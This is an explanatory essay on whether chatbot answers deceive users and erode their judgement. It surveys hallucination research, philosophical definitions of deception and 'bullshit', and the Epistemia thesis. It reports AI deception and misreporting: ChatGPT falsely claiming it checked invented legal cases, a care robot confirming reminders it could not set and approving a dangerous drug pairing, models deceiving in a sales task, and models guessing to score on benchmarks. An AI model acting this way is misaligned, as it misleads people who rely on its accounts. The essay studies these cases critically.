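# Chatbot Deception and Its Effects on Human Judgement and Self-Trust

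## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a language model, a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text. The best known is ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, whose *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company's products. Suppose an ordinary user, Anna, asks ChatGPT a factual question every evening, such as how long cooked rice keeps or whether a story about a vaccine is true. She gets a clear paragraph within seconds, and usually she reads it and closes the window.

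Some philosophers and scientists think this habit harms her. Their argument breaks into five claims, and few writers defend all of them:

1. The answers deceive Anna. They read like the work of someone who knows, and no such knowledge stands behind them.
2. She cannot tell them from human knowledge.
3. She therefore defers, which means that she adopts the answers without checking them.
4. Repeated deference weakens her unaided judgement, so that after some months or years she is worse at telling true from false on her own.
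5. This distorts her self-trust (her reliance on her own faculties and judgement) and fosters self-deception, the holding of a false belief because one wants it to be true.

Most of the chain was already in *Deceptive AI Ecosystems* (2023), which appeared about seven months after ChatGPT and described the chatbot's use as a layered process of "dishonesty, deception, and self-deception". The paper expected this to lead to unwarranted trust and make users more vulnerable to misinformation. Later writers tend to focus on one end of the chain. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, concentrates on the first three claims in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports, but whose explanations still sound right. Quattrociocchi and his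 colleagues use the term Epistemia for the resulting condition, in which plausible wording takes the place of checking whether a claim is justified. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) starts from the other end, warning that the ease of just asking may undermine the habits through which people build judgement, too gradually for anyone to notice. South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026) similarly suggests that human brainpower could suffer "for lack of use".

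The claims are more loosely linked than they appear in the list. Anna may defer because the answers have mostly turned out right, or because she is tired and the rice is cheap, and she could do so for either reason without having been deceived. The second claim also combines two abilities, telling machine text from human text and telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and a person could have either without the other. The first hardly matters to Anna, who opened ChatGPT herself, though the second matters a great deal. Quattrociocchi grants that users know "on some level" that they are reading an imitation.

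### Why the answers sound sure

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and computes, at each point, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. To answer Anna, the trained model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Its prose sounds human because it was trained on human prose. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) stress in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that this procedure produces true and false continuations in exactly the same way.

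*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that some falsehoods are close to unavoidable during pretraining. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one from the others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to give false answers on at least a fifth of them. This result follows from fitting any model to the distribution of language, whether or not it predicts one word at a time, and it holds even when the training text contains no errors.

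Post-training then turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, and it rewards a confident tone. People rate competing answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones; *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the tests developers use to compare models also encourage guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-twenty chance of being right therefore gains a twentieth of a point, on average, by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it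 to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

An assured tone gives Anna little help in picking out the false answers, even if most answers are true. Models have some usable signals of their own uncertainty, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also reports, and larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But the incentives just described do little to make that uncertainty show in the answers she reads.

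### Being deceived and no longer practising

A loss of skill does not by itself show harm from deception, because an honest and accurate tool could cause the same loss through lack of practice. If Anna's chatbot were always correct, each answer came with a frank statement of its certainty, and she never forgot that she was dealing with a machine, she would not be deceived. Yet after two years she might well be worse at working out for herself whether a story about a vaccine is true, because she had stopped doing it. Evidence that skill declines through lack of practice is therefore not evidence that it declines through deception, or the reverse.

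Psychologists call what she does each evening offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. Offloading doesn't require deception; writing a shopping list is another example. When offloading goes on long enough to wear away an ability the person once had, researchers call the loss deskilling. The account of deskilling in *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, doesn't require deception either. Each act of delegation may be reasonable, and the harm comes from many of them adding up.

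Honest tools do not always have this effect. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, but also two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They suggest that chatbots might be worse than either tool because older tools took over storage and calculation, while a chatbot takes over composing the thought itself. This hypothesis concerns lost practice, so it would apply to the perfect chatbot as much as to the real one.

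Separating the two causes is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. The remedy for deception is more accurate answers and franker wording. For lost practice, *AI as Teammate* recommends bringing the practice back. Greater accuracy could make that problem worse, because it gives Anna a better reason to stop checking. Deception can also do harm without any loss of skill. If Anna eats the rice because of one false answer on the first evening, her judgement is still as good as it was the day before.

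The causes can also combine. A chatbot's misleading fluency might make Anna defer to it, and she might then lose practice in judging for herself. Or a misleading chatbot might damage her judgement without any loss of practice, by teaching her to treat smooth prose as a sign of truth. A finding that heavy users do worse would not alone establish either explanation.

### Two forerunners

Plato made both complaints about writing in a single speech in the *Phaedrus*, which the Perseus digital library hosts in English translation. Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers letters to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that letters will bring forgetfulness through lost practice, because those who learn them "will not practice their memory". He adds that pupils will gain "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom", since they will read many things without instruction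 and seem to know them. This second complaint is closer to deception, though the pupils cause it as much as they suffer from it. Thamus could be right on the first point and wrong on the second, since readers may well memorise less than their ancestors without being more foolish. Socrates also objects that written words look intelligent but only repeat themselves when you question them. That objection no longer holds for chatbots, because Anna can keep questioning ChatGPT and get something new each time.

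The other forerunner is Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote ELIZA, the ancestor of today's chatbots. The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords and applied a template to it (Weizenbaum, 1966). It could answer a sentence beginning "I am" with "How long have you been" and the rest of the user's words, whatever they meant. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly returns the patient's remarks as questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his accounts of the episode, along with his later conclusion that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

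That conclusion goes further than the anecdote supports. The secretary's wish for privacy does not show that she thought the program understood her. People also want privacy for a diary, and *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes a comparison of the program's printed sessions to a diary. The project could not establish who she was, and it found signs that Weizenbaum had tidied up the sample conversation he published. The story does support the more modest but useful claim that knowing they are talking to a machine does not stop people from treating it in some ways as a person, but it provides no evidence about lost skill.

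### Measuring judgement

Whether Anna's judgement has weakened is too vague a question to test as it stands. Two measures make it sharper.

Truth discernment is the ability to rate true claims as true and false claims as false. Researchers usually show people true and false news headlines, ask how accurate each one is, and subtract the average rating of the false headlines from that of the true ones. Someone who believes everything or nothing scores zero. A chatbot that made people equally suspicious of all claims would therefore reduce their belief in falsehoods without improving their discernment.

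People are better at telling true news from false than talk of a post-truth age suggests. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. People therefore have considerable ability to lose. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to chatbot answers, because false headlines are often recognisably sensational or slanted, whereas a chatbot writes false sentences in the same even prose as true ones.

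Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often that person is right. If Anna is well calibrated, then about 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence are correct. The simplest summary of a mismatch, set out in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, is

overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct.

If Anna is on average 80% confident and gets 60% right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A negative difference would mean she is underconfident. In that study, 213 Swedish adults who judged statements about geography were on average 70% confident and got 67% right, so they were overconfident by three points.

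Averages can hide bad calibration. Suppose Anna feels 90% sure on half the questions and 50% sure on the other half, but gets 70% right in each half. Her mean confidence is 70%, so her overconfidence is zero, even though her confidence is off by 20 points in each half. Researchers therefore also compute a calibration score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Anna's score is 0.2², or 0.04, while perfect calibration would score zero.

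A test should also distinguish people's confidence in a chatbot's answers from their confidence in their own. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) found that people generally believed a model's answers to be more accurate than they were. Such misplaced trust in a model is relevant to whether Anna will defer to it, but measuring misplaced trust in herself requires asking about answers she reached alone.

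### Which evidence can test which claim

Whether a chatbot's answers deceive depends first on what deception is, a conceptual question that no experiment can settle. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, hold that ChatGPT can mislead but not intentionally. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count the imitation of human text as deception if it systematically causes false beliefs in the service of some goal other than truth. Under Park and colleagues' definition, it also matters how often users end up believing something false, which is an empirical question.

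Laboratory experiments can test whether people can tell machine text from human text and good answers from bad, provided that they test the two abilities separately. They can also test deference, but mainly with wrong answers, because a participant who agrees with a correct answer may have already known it. Records of real conversations show what people ask and whether they push back, but not whether they checked the answers elsewhere. Researchers depend on surveys and interviews to find that out, and people may misremember what they did or be unwilling to admit it.

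To test whether chatbots weaken judgement, a trial has to compare how people who have used a chatbot perform without it and how people who never had it perform. Both groups also need a test beforehand, to distinguish a skill someone lost from one they never acquired. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) recognises in its evidence review that surveys linking heavy use to poorer critical thinking cannot establish this, because people who find such thinking hard may use chatbots more. Showing that people do better with the chatbot than without it is not enough either, since the same would be expected of any useful tool. Because the claim is about repeated deference, a single afternoon is too short. Studies lasting weeks are more informative, but they are still much shorter than the years that more pessimistic writers have in mind.

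To test effects on self-trust, the same trials would have to measure people's confidence as well as their accuracy on questions they answer alone, before and after using the chatbot. Interviews can add descriptions of how it feels to doubt or overrate oneself. Self-deception is harder to test because a researcher must show that a belief is false, that the person had good evidence against it, and that they kept believing it because they wanted to. Case reports can establish that this has happened to a chatbot user, but not how often it happens or whether it would have happened without the chatbot.

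Even a sound trial that found a decline would not show what caused it. Comparing an accurate chatbot with an inaccurate one would not help much, because users who catch errors may start checking again and get more practice. A better design would give two groups the same answers with the same errors, but word every answer confidently for one group and state uncertainty frankly for the other. Both groups would use the chatbot equally often for weeks, then judge claims without it. If only the first group got worse, misleading presentation would be the likely cause. If both declined by the same amount relative to people who had no chatbot, lost practice would be the better explanation.

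## Whether chatbot answers count as deception

Suppose Anna asks ChatGPT about her rights in a dispute with her landlord over a deposit. ChatGPT cites a court case in her favour, with names, a year and a page number, but the case does not exist. She then writes that the dispute is making her miserable, and ChatGPT replies, "I understand how you feel." Whether either reply deceives her depends on what deception requires, which philosophers disagree about.

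Both sentences have real counterparts. In the summer of 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the program whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases. According to the philosopher P.D. Magnus in *On trusting chatbots*, it could not consult any. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, quotes a similar expression of sympathy. A user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its wrong answers had cost $130, and Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating such a loss could be.

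### Intention or effect

The loosest definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe something false. By that definition, an out-of-date bus timetable deceives anyone who believes it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that philosophers including James Mahon and Thomas Carson have criticised the definition for counting such mistakes as deception. The usual solution is to require intent, so that deceiving means deliberately causing someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Mahon's survey of the debate, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), treats the definition of deception separately from whether deceiving is wrong. The two questions are separate, since a surprise party deceives its guest harmlessly and a sincere mistake about a drug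 dose can kill someone.

To deceive Anna intentionally with the invented case, ChatGPT would have to believe the case is fictitious and want her to think it is real. That is a demanding condition for a program that draws one token after another from its probabilities, but not an absurd one. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, whose view Magnus and colleagues cite but do not adopt, think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are at least somewhat like beliefs. But even if a model in some sense represents a case name as improbable, it doesn't follow that the model plans to pass the case off as genuine.

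Carson relaxes the requirement about belief, so that someone can deceive without believing the claim to be false. A salesman who assures a buyer that a car has never been in an accident, without having checked, deceives the buyer if it has been in one. Like a guessing chatbot, the salesman has no settled view of the matter. But he still intends the buyer to believe him, so Carson's definition does not resolve the problem of intention.

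Other philosophers also drop the requirement that deception be intentional. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes Ellin's view that deception "can be inadvertent" and may consist of true statements that mislead. Some would also count keeping a person from a true belief as deception. By that test, ChatGPT could deceive Anna while citing a genuine case if it left out how little evidence it had for its answer.

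Park and colleagues' functional definition of deception does not require intention, but the false beliefs must arise systematically and serve some goal other than truth. One invented case is not systematic. But if such inventions recur because training and testing favour a confident guess over "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues argue, then the citation counts as deception under this definition. The sympathetic sentence certainly recurs, and it plausibly serves to keep the conversation pleasant, but it may not create a false belief. If Anna reads "I understand how you feel" the way she reads "Yours sincerely" at the foot of a letter, she ends up believing nothing false.

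The functional definition is based on effects, which researchers can try to measure. In one task, Abdulhai and colleagues had one language model play the seller of a house with five features and another play the buyer. They gave the seller the true features and asked it to bring the buyer to a viewing, but did not tell it to deceive. In their illustration, the seller calls a small house "quite spacious". Another model estimated the buyer's beliefs after each turn, and the researchers measured how far these were from the facts. Across four such tasks, the models behaved deceptively in about 26% of turns even when their instructions seemed harmless.

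We can infer little about Anna from that figure, since a seller has a motive to mislead that an adviser on deposits lacks, and the buyer was a program built to believe nearly everything it heard. Their finding about how to measure deception is more relevant to the definition. The distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth matched human judgements of deception better than the other measures they tried, including counts of false statements. People seem to care a good deal about what the listener ends up believing when they call something deceptive.

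Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, argues that a system is capable of deception only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems that pass this test then differ along five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. The account is therefore better suited to describing a system than to judging a single sentence. Whether ChatGPT passes the test depends on what counts as its own goal. If a tendency that developers trained into a model counts, both of Anna's sentences could be uses of a capacity to deceive. The citation would then rate high on skilfulness, since two lawyers failed to spot a similar one, though nothing about it suggests much situational awareness.

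### What the false belief is about

The philosopher John Danaher, writing about robots, sorts deception into three kinds according to what it is about. *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* (Ranisch and Haltaufderheide, 2024) applies two of them to language models. External state deception is about the world, and the invented court case is an example. Superficial state deception occurs when a machine gives signs of a state or capacity that it lacks, and one of the paper's examples is "I understand how you feel". The third kind, hidden state deception, occurs when a machine conceals a capacity that it has. Neither of Anna's two sentences is an example of this, but a chatbot that told her it kept no record of her messages while storing them would be.

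Danaher doubts that superficial state deception is really deception, because people also rely on outward behaviour when they credit one another with feelings. His doubt has some force when a machine expresses sympathy, but very little when it makes a false claim about what it can do. Such a claim can be as dangerous as a false claim about the world. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide tested a commercial care app that ran ChatGPT on Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot sold partly for work with the elderly. Testers asked it in German to remind them to take their medication. It had no reminder function, yet it confirmed the reminder in all 154 completed runs of the simplest test. When testers talked to it freely, it confirmed a reminder in 28 of 36 conversations, and each time it also agreed to remind them to take ibuprofen together with torasemide, a diuretic with which ibuprofen interacts dangerously.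 The testers were not patients and were not deceived, so the study shows how readily the robot gave false assurances, but not how often people would act on them.

Media historian Simone Natale calls milder cases "banal deception", meaning the everyday illusions built into media and machines, in which users take part. Similarly, film audiences know they are seeing still pictures shown quickly enough to look like movement, and they keep watching. "I understand how you feel" fits the term closely, because the phrase makes the exchange feel like a conversation and Anna helps by answering as though someone had spoken. The court case does not fit, because she wanted a real precedent and an illusion of one is of no use to her.

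### Indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether they do. Such a speaker may say nothing false, but he misrepresents "his enterprise", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. He seems to be telling people how things are when he is doing something else.

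Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucination", which suggests a machine that perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They call an utterance bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit otherwise.

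They argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit because it is indifferent to truth, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design suggests that they are directed at producing convincing, human-like text, and it produces true sentences only because these are often likely ones. Their case for hard bullshit requires more. They argue that training gives a system a function, much as artificial selection does when people breed animals or plants for chosen traits. ChatGPT's function, on their account, is to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation, and a function of this kind may amount to an intention. They admit that this step relies on controversial views about the mind.

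Soft bullshit is by definition not an attempt to deceive. Anyone who cites the argument that chatbots produce bullshit as proof that they deceive must therefore show that they produce hard bullshit, or attribute the deception to someone other than the program.

Their critics have attacked even the soft version. Fisher questions whether something without a mind can be indifferent, or can say anything at all. Wind in the trees may make the sound "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. She keeps the idea but redefines it, so that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a factual claim it hasn't first assessed for truth. Under this definition, a model may or may not bullshit. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave her a detailed story of how John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond in front of photographers. In November it replied to the same prompt that there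 was no record of such an incident. Trying one prompt twice can't show what had changed inside the system, but it does show that the way language models work doesn't make a habit of inventing permanent.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, as Wyatt reports in *Output first*, add that developers now tune models for correctness and that such models appear to track the truth to some extent. They also find it odd to condemn useful answers along with useless ones. Wyatt contrasts a chatbot's list of five nonexistent articles with a chatbot's report that identified real flaws in a draft paper's arguments. Hicks and his colleagues would have to call both bullshit. Wyatt proposes to judge the output instead: an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this test, Anna's fictitious precedent is bullshit, but a correct account of her rights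 would not be. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that the original argument has implausible implications and that philosophical accounts of what artefacts are for give a better picture of language models.

Magnus accepts that chatbots' factual claims are bullshit, because a chatbot has a model of what people write but no independent access to the things they write about. But Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that the charge does not extend to apologies. A speaker can be indifferent to whether "The deposit is refundable" is true, but "I apologise" is neither true nor false. Apologising means accepting blame and committing to behave better, and a chatbot's apology is defective because nobody is there to do these things. They suggest either extending Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to cover indifference to whether an act succeeds, or finding a new disparaging word.

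"I understand how you feel" falls between the two. It is grammatically a claim that could be false, but it mostly serves to comfort, as an apology does. Magnus and colleagues regard a chatbot's expressions of sympathy as "just more words".

### Training that rewards sounding sure

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) attributes the indifference to the model's training rather than to its mind. On this view, raters' preference for confident answers produces a system that answers courteously whether or not it has any basis for its answer. In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks a chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it answers 3:47 p.m. When the user points out that it has no access to the current time, it agrees and apologises.

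Despite the title, DeVilling denies that this is deception and calls it "structural indifference", a condition that requires no deceiver. The paper's most useful point is that a model's wording can mislead even when its internal estimates are accurate. Suppose a model answers fifty trivia questions, assigns each of its answers a 70% chance of being right, and gets 35 right. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but if every reply takes the form "The answer is X", a user who trusts it picks up fifteen false beliefs with no hint of which they are.

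DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth plays no part in the reward. A rater who knows the answer can mark down a wrong reply, and DeVilling notes that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, includes truthfulness among the principles it trains on. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that training rewards a confident tone separately from correctness. That would be enough to explain why the invented precedent reads just like a real one.

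The accounts divide over Anna's two sentences as follows.

| Account | Invented court case | "I understand how you feel" |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional definition | No, unless the model takes the case to be fake and wants her to believe in it | No, unless the model means to pass as understanding |
| Carson's version | No, for want of an intention; believing the case fake is not required | No, for the same reason |
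| Functional definition | Yes, if such inventions recur and serve a goal other than truth | Only if users come to believe it |
| Dung | Possibly, if the model has goals of its own | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Banal deception | No, she gains nothing from the illusion and takes no part in it | Yes, she helps to keep it up |
| Danaher's kinds | Yes, about the world | About apparent inner states, though Danaher doubts that this is deception |
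| Soft bullshit | No, indifference without an attempt to mislead | No, for the same reason |
| Hard bullshit | Yes, about what the program is doing | Yes, the program poses as someone who feels |
| DeVilling | No, training rewards a sure tone | No, training rewards courtesy |

### Fiction, warnings and honest mistakes

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that people who talk to chatbots are mostly engaged in make-believe. He draws on Kendall Walton's theory, in which real objects serve as props that prompt people to imagine things. Some make-believe also teaches people about the real world. For example, someone who says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to picture Italy as a boot, and the listener learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks that a user similarly pretends that ChatGPT is telling her something, without believing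 that it is a speaker, and may learn something true by doing so.

Mallory's main example is Weizenbaum's secretary. If she had really believed that ELIZA was a person, he reasons, she would have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He finds it more plausible that she was absorbed in a fiction and didn't want a colleague watching. He adds that if chatbot users in general believed that chatbots were people, this would be a mass delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale. He grants that some people are deluded, such as those who argue with a bot on Twitter thinking it is human.

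Mallory's view is a good answer to the charge that "I understand how you feel" deceives everyone who reads it, but a much weaker one in the court case. Anna may be pretending when she treats ChatGPT as an adviser, but she comes away with a false belief about the precedent, which she sincerely holds when she cites it to her landlord.

Magnus and colleagues criticise a chatbot's expressions of sympathy more than its citations. They accept, for the sake of argument, that it is useful to pretend a chatbot makes assertions, since a user can learn from reliable ones. They argue that pretending it apologises teaches nobody anything about the world. That may be so, but a pretence can be useless without being deceptive, and people take comfort from characters in novels. Their stronger argument is that some companies do not present their chatbots as make-believe. The website of Replika, a companion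 chatbot, calls it "the AI companion who cares".

A related defence is that users know they are dealing with a machine, because the product is openly presented as one. This answers the charge of hard bullshit, which requires an attempt to make readers think that a being with beliefs and intentions is addressing them. Any such attempt has largely failed with Anna, who knows what she opened. But knowing that ChatGPT is a machine doesn't help her spot the fictitious case. The fined lawyers knew it too, and were misled because they falsely believed the machine had checked a database. A general warning that answers may contain errors still leaves her to find out which ones do, and whether such labels change how people read is a question for experiments. Magnus and colleagues add that what users would say on reflection may not match how they take a chatbot's words in the middle of a conversation.

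An honest error is not deception. A doctor who misreads a scan misinforms the patient, but the error is honest because the doctor, besides meaning no harm, was trying to get it right and would be expected to admit being unsure. Some of a chatbot's falsehoods resemble this, notably those that pretraining makes close to unavoidable, and an isolated wrong date can pass as an honest error. A steady run of guesses worded as facts cannot, when the developers' own tests encourage guessing. ChatGPT's assurance that it had double-checked the cases is even harder to class as an honest error, because it reported a search that had never taken place.

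### Who would be deceiving

If Anna has been deceived, someone or something must have deceived her. The model is the most obvious candidate, but also the least certain. Unless we use the functional definition or accept, as Ellin does, that deception can be inadvertent, we have to settle whether the model has intentions or goals before we can call it a deceiver.

The company has intentions, but it doesn't intend Anna to believe in a fictitious court case, which does its reputation no good. Carson's version of the intentional definition gives a stronger case for calling the answers deceptive, because the company wants users to believe its chatbot's answers in general and knows that some of them are false. It is much like the salesman who vouches for cars he hasn't inspected. The company can reply that it also tells users to check the answers. The strength of that reply depends on how plainly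 it tells them and whether the chatbot then undermines the advice by claiming to have checked already.

The company's position is weaker when its chatbot says "I understand how you feel." Ranisch and Haltaufderheide observe that such phrases may be a deliberate design choice or an unplanned effect of the model. If the company chose them deliberately, hoping people would feel understood by something it believes cannot understand, it is deceiving users even under the strict definition, which requires intent. It could design the chatbot to avoid these phrases. Magnus and colleagues mention a proposal that chatbots should not use the word "I" at all, though they allow that there may be practical reasons to keep it.

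Users can be deceivers too. Hicks and his colleagues describe a student who hands in a chatbot's essay without caring whether it is accurate, and they count the student as the bullshitter and ChatGPT as the machine. The lawyers come close to this, since they gave a court citations they had not looked up. In the *Scientific American* article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the same philosophers warn that treating the program as an agent may shift blame away from its users and programmers. Users can also contribute to their own deception. If Anna is lonely and wants to believe that ChatGPT understands her, she may be partly deceiving herself, which needs a separate account. That does not apply to the court case, where she only asked a question and got a false answer.

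### What the choice of definition changes

Under the intentional definition, chatbots mostly don't deceive their users when they give ordinary factual answers. The claim of deception is most plausible when a company has designed a chatbot to display feelings. Anyone who thinks that chatbots damage people's judgement of facts would therefore have to argue this without claiming deception. Much of the argument would still hold, since Anna can adopt a false answer, or stop working things out for herself, even if nobody meant to mislead her.

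Under the functional definition, the claim is about how often Anna comes away with a false belief because the system serves some goal other than truth. That frequency will vary by chatbot and topic, and it should fall as models become more accurate and indicate uncertainty more clearly. Any harm from deception should fall too, but harm from lost practice may not.

Every chatbot answer, correct or not, is soft bullshit as Hicks and his colleagues define it. If that is what harms Anna, a trial comparing confident with frank wording could not separate its effect from that of lost practice, because both groups would be reading text produced without concern for truth. The groups would differ under the functional definition, since frank wording should leave readers with fewer false beliefs. The claim that deception in particular weakens judgement can be tested only under a definition that allows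 such a difference.

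## Whether chatbot answers are knowledge or an imitation of it

A person can hold a true belief without knowing that it is true. Someone who correctly guesses a stranger's birthday has the right date but doesn't know it. So even if nobody deceives Anna and the answer she reads is correct, she may believe it without knowing it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that chatbots put their users in roughly this position, and that more accurate answers would not help.

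### The Epistemia argument

Their argument starts from how a model produces text, which they picture as a random walk through a network. Every token is a point in the network, and every step from one token to the next has a probability. They write P(w | c) for the probability that token w follows c, the text so far. Say c is "Cooked rice keeps in the fridge for", and the model gives "three" a probability of 50%, "four" 30% and "seven" 5% (the figures are invented). The program may draw any of these without checking which is right. Settings that make the draw more random only change how often "seven" comes up. A larger model estimates the probabilities more finely, but in their view it still has no way to check whether a likely answer is valid.

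Most people would accept this account of the draw but disagree about how the model arrives at the 50%. One could describe anything that writes one word at a time, including a person at a keyboard, as a random walk if each probability may depend on all the previous words, so this description alone can't show that the model evaluates nothing. To show that, Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages, pair each with a step in a language model, and describe a "fault line" at each pair.

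| Fault line | Human judgement | Language model | An error they attribute to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Starts from perception and social contact | Starts from text | Reads "say that again and see what happens" as neutral |
| Parsing | Picks out objects, people and intentions | Cuts a string into tokens | Splits "therapist" into "the rapist" |
| Experience | Uses memories, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Uses statistical associations between words | Accepts physically impossible events |
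| Motivation | Follows emotions, goals and values | Has no aims of its own | Gives lopsided moral verdicts after training on human ratings |
| Causality | Reasons about causes and alternatives | Relies on correlations in text | Does much worse on unfamiliar causal relations |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | Notices doubt and can withhold judgement | Has no such monitor and must always produce something | Invents facts |
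| Value | Commits a person who has something at stake | Predicts likely words with nothing at stake | Contradicts itself at no cost |

The seven entries are not equally secure. A language model has no childhood and no reputation to lose, and that won't change with the next release. But the entries on causality and metacognition are claims about what models can do, and such claims go out of date. The entry on metacognition also confuses producing text with producing an answer. A model must always produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know".

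Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that these differences produce epistemia, in which plausible wording takes the place of checking. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much, because calling something automation bias assumes that the source could in principle deserve trust. They also say that epistemia "does not depend on error rates". A search engine gave Anna a page of documents to compare, whereas ChatGPT gives her a finished conclusion. Even if every conclusion were correct, she would have skipped the comparison, and the researchers expect her to skip it more readily as the answers become more persuasive.

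If the answers are accurate, though, the harm cannot be false beliefs. It looks much more like lost practice at evaluating claims, and only studies of users can show whether they really stop evaluating. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* describes the experiments behind the idea. They compared six models with human evaluators, so they are evidence about how models judge, not about what years of reliance do to a person. Doctors and encyclopaedias also hand over finished conclusions, so chatbots are a special case only if it matters that the source itself has evaluated nothing.

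### Whether models track truth

Magnus makes a similar claim about chatbots, which he thinks model only what people write. He considers an apparent counterexample, in which researchers trained a language model only on records of games of Othello, a board game, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. He answers that a chatbot also trains on everything people write about Othello, including Shakespeare's play, so any model of the game is part of a model of talk, and other talk can disrupt it. This explains why a chatbot might make an illegal move. But in giving this answer, Magnus concedes that learning to predict text can produce a representation of what the text is about.

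Mathematics gives a harder test. An early case is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with a search for proofs. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, after people had translated them into a formal language. It needed up to three days for a problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Its proofs are still correct, because they passed a proof checker called Lean, a program that goes through a proof line by line and rejects it unless every step follows by fixed rules.

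Quattrociocchi and colleagues allow that outside mechanisms can hold a model's output to the facts, so they could reply that AlphaProof only proposed steps and the checker tested them. But the checker proposes nothing. If AlphaProof had produced merely plausible-sounding mathematics, it could have run for far longer than three days without a long proof passing the checker. It must have proposed valid steps much more often than an ability to imitate mathematical prose would explain. The checker still matters, because AlphaProof learned to propose such steps through training that rewarded proofs the checker accepted, but Anna has no such checker for questions about rice.

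Researchers have also looked inside the models for information about whether a sentence is true. A model converts a sentence into long lists of numbers at each of its layers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to sort these lists by some property of the sentence, such as whether it is true. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the lists must contain information about that property.

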